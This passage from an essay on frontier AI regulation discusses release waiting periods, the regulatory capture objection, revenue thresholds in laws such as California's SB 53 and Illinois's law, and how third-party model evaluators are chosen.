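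A waiting period again raises the problem of definitions, because someone must decide what "much stronger" means. A company could release a large improvement to its researchers in five small steps, none of which seemed to qualify. Evaluators inside the company would be more likely to notice this than officials who read a quarterly report, which is a good reason to adopt the two measures together. But as with a joint slowdown, developers not covered by the rule would gain an advantage.

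### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, now an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, "AI leaders beg", December 2026). In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (The New Republic, 2026), Noah, who is no ally of the administration, also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The usual charge is that big companies want expensive rules because small competitors can't afford them. If evaluations cost $5 million a year, the large company in the example would pay less than a hundredth of 1% of its revenue, while the small firm would pay an eighth. A rule that applied to both would be a serious barrier for the small firm. The state laws answer this objection by putting the main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the $1 billion spending trigger would do the same. But the exemption that protects small firms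 could also leave a dangerous model outside those duties, so a legislature can't remove one problem without making the other worse.

The industry has also been divided. According to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53, Anthropic supported the bill, two industry groups opposed it and three more opposed it unless it was amended. *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) cites an October poll in which 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans favoured stricter rules. None of this rules out regulatory capture, since a popular law can still suit the company that helped to write it.

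Regulatory capture may be more likely to produce weak rules than expensive ones. California's legislature noted that the major developers were publishing safety frameworks before SB 53 required them to, so the law mostly made existing practice compulsory. A weak federal law that cancelled stronger state laws would benefit a developer far more than a barrier against start-ups would. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's June proposal gave much more detail on overriding state law than on measuring risks, setting thresholds or choosing assessors. Anthropic says Congress should override state laws only with rules at least as strict. That is a fair test for any of the drafts, including the one linked to Anthropic.

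A developer that can pick its own evaluator has an incentive to pick a lenient one. The Decoder reports that Anthropic proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, which would remove most of that choice. Illinois left the choice to the developer. In September the Senate negotiators were still arguing about who would run the tests.
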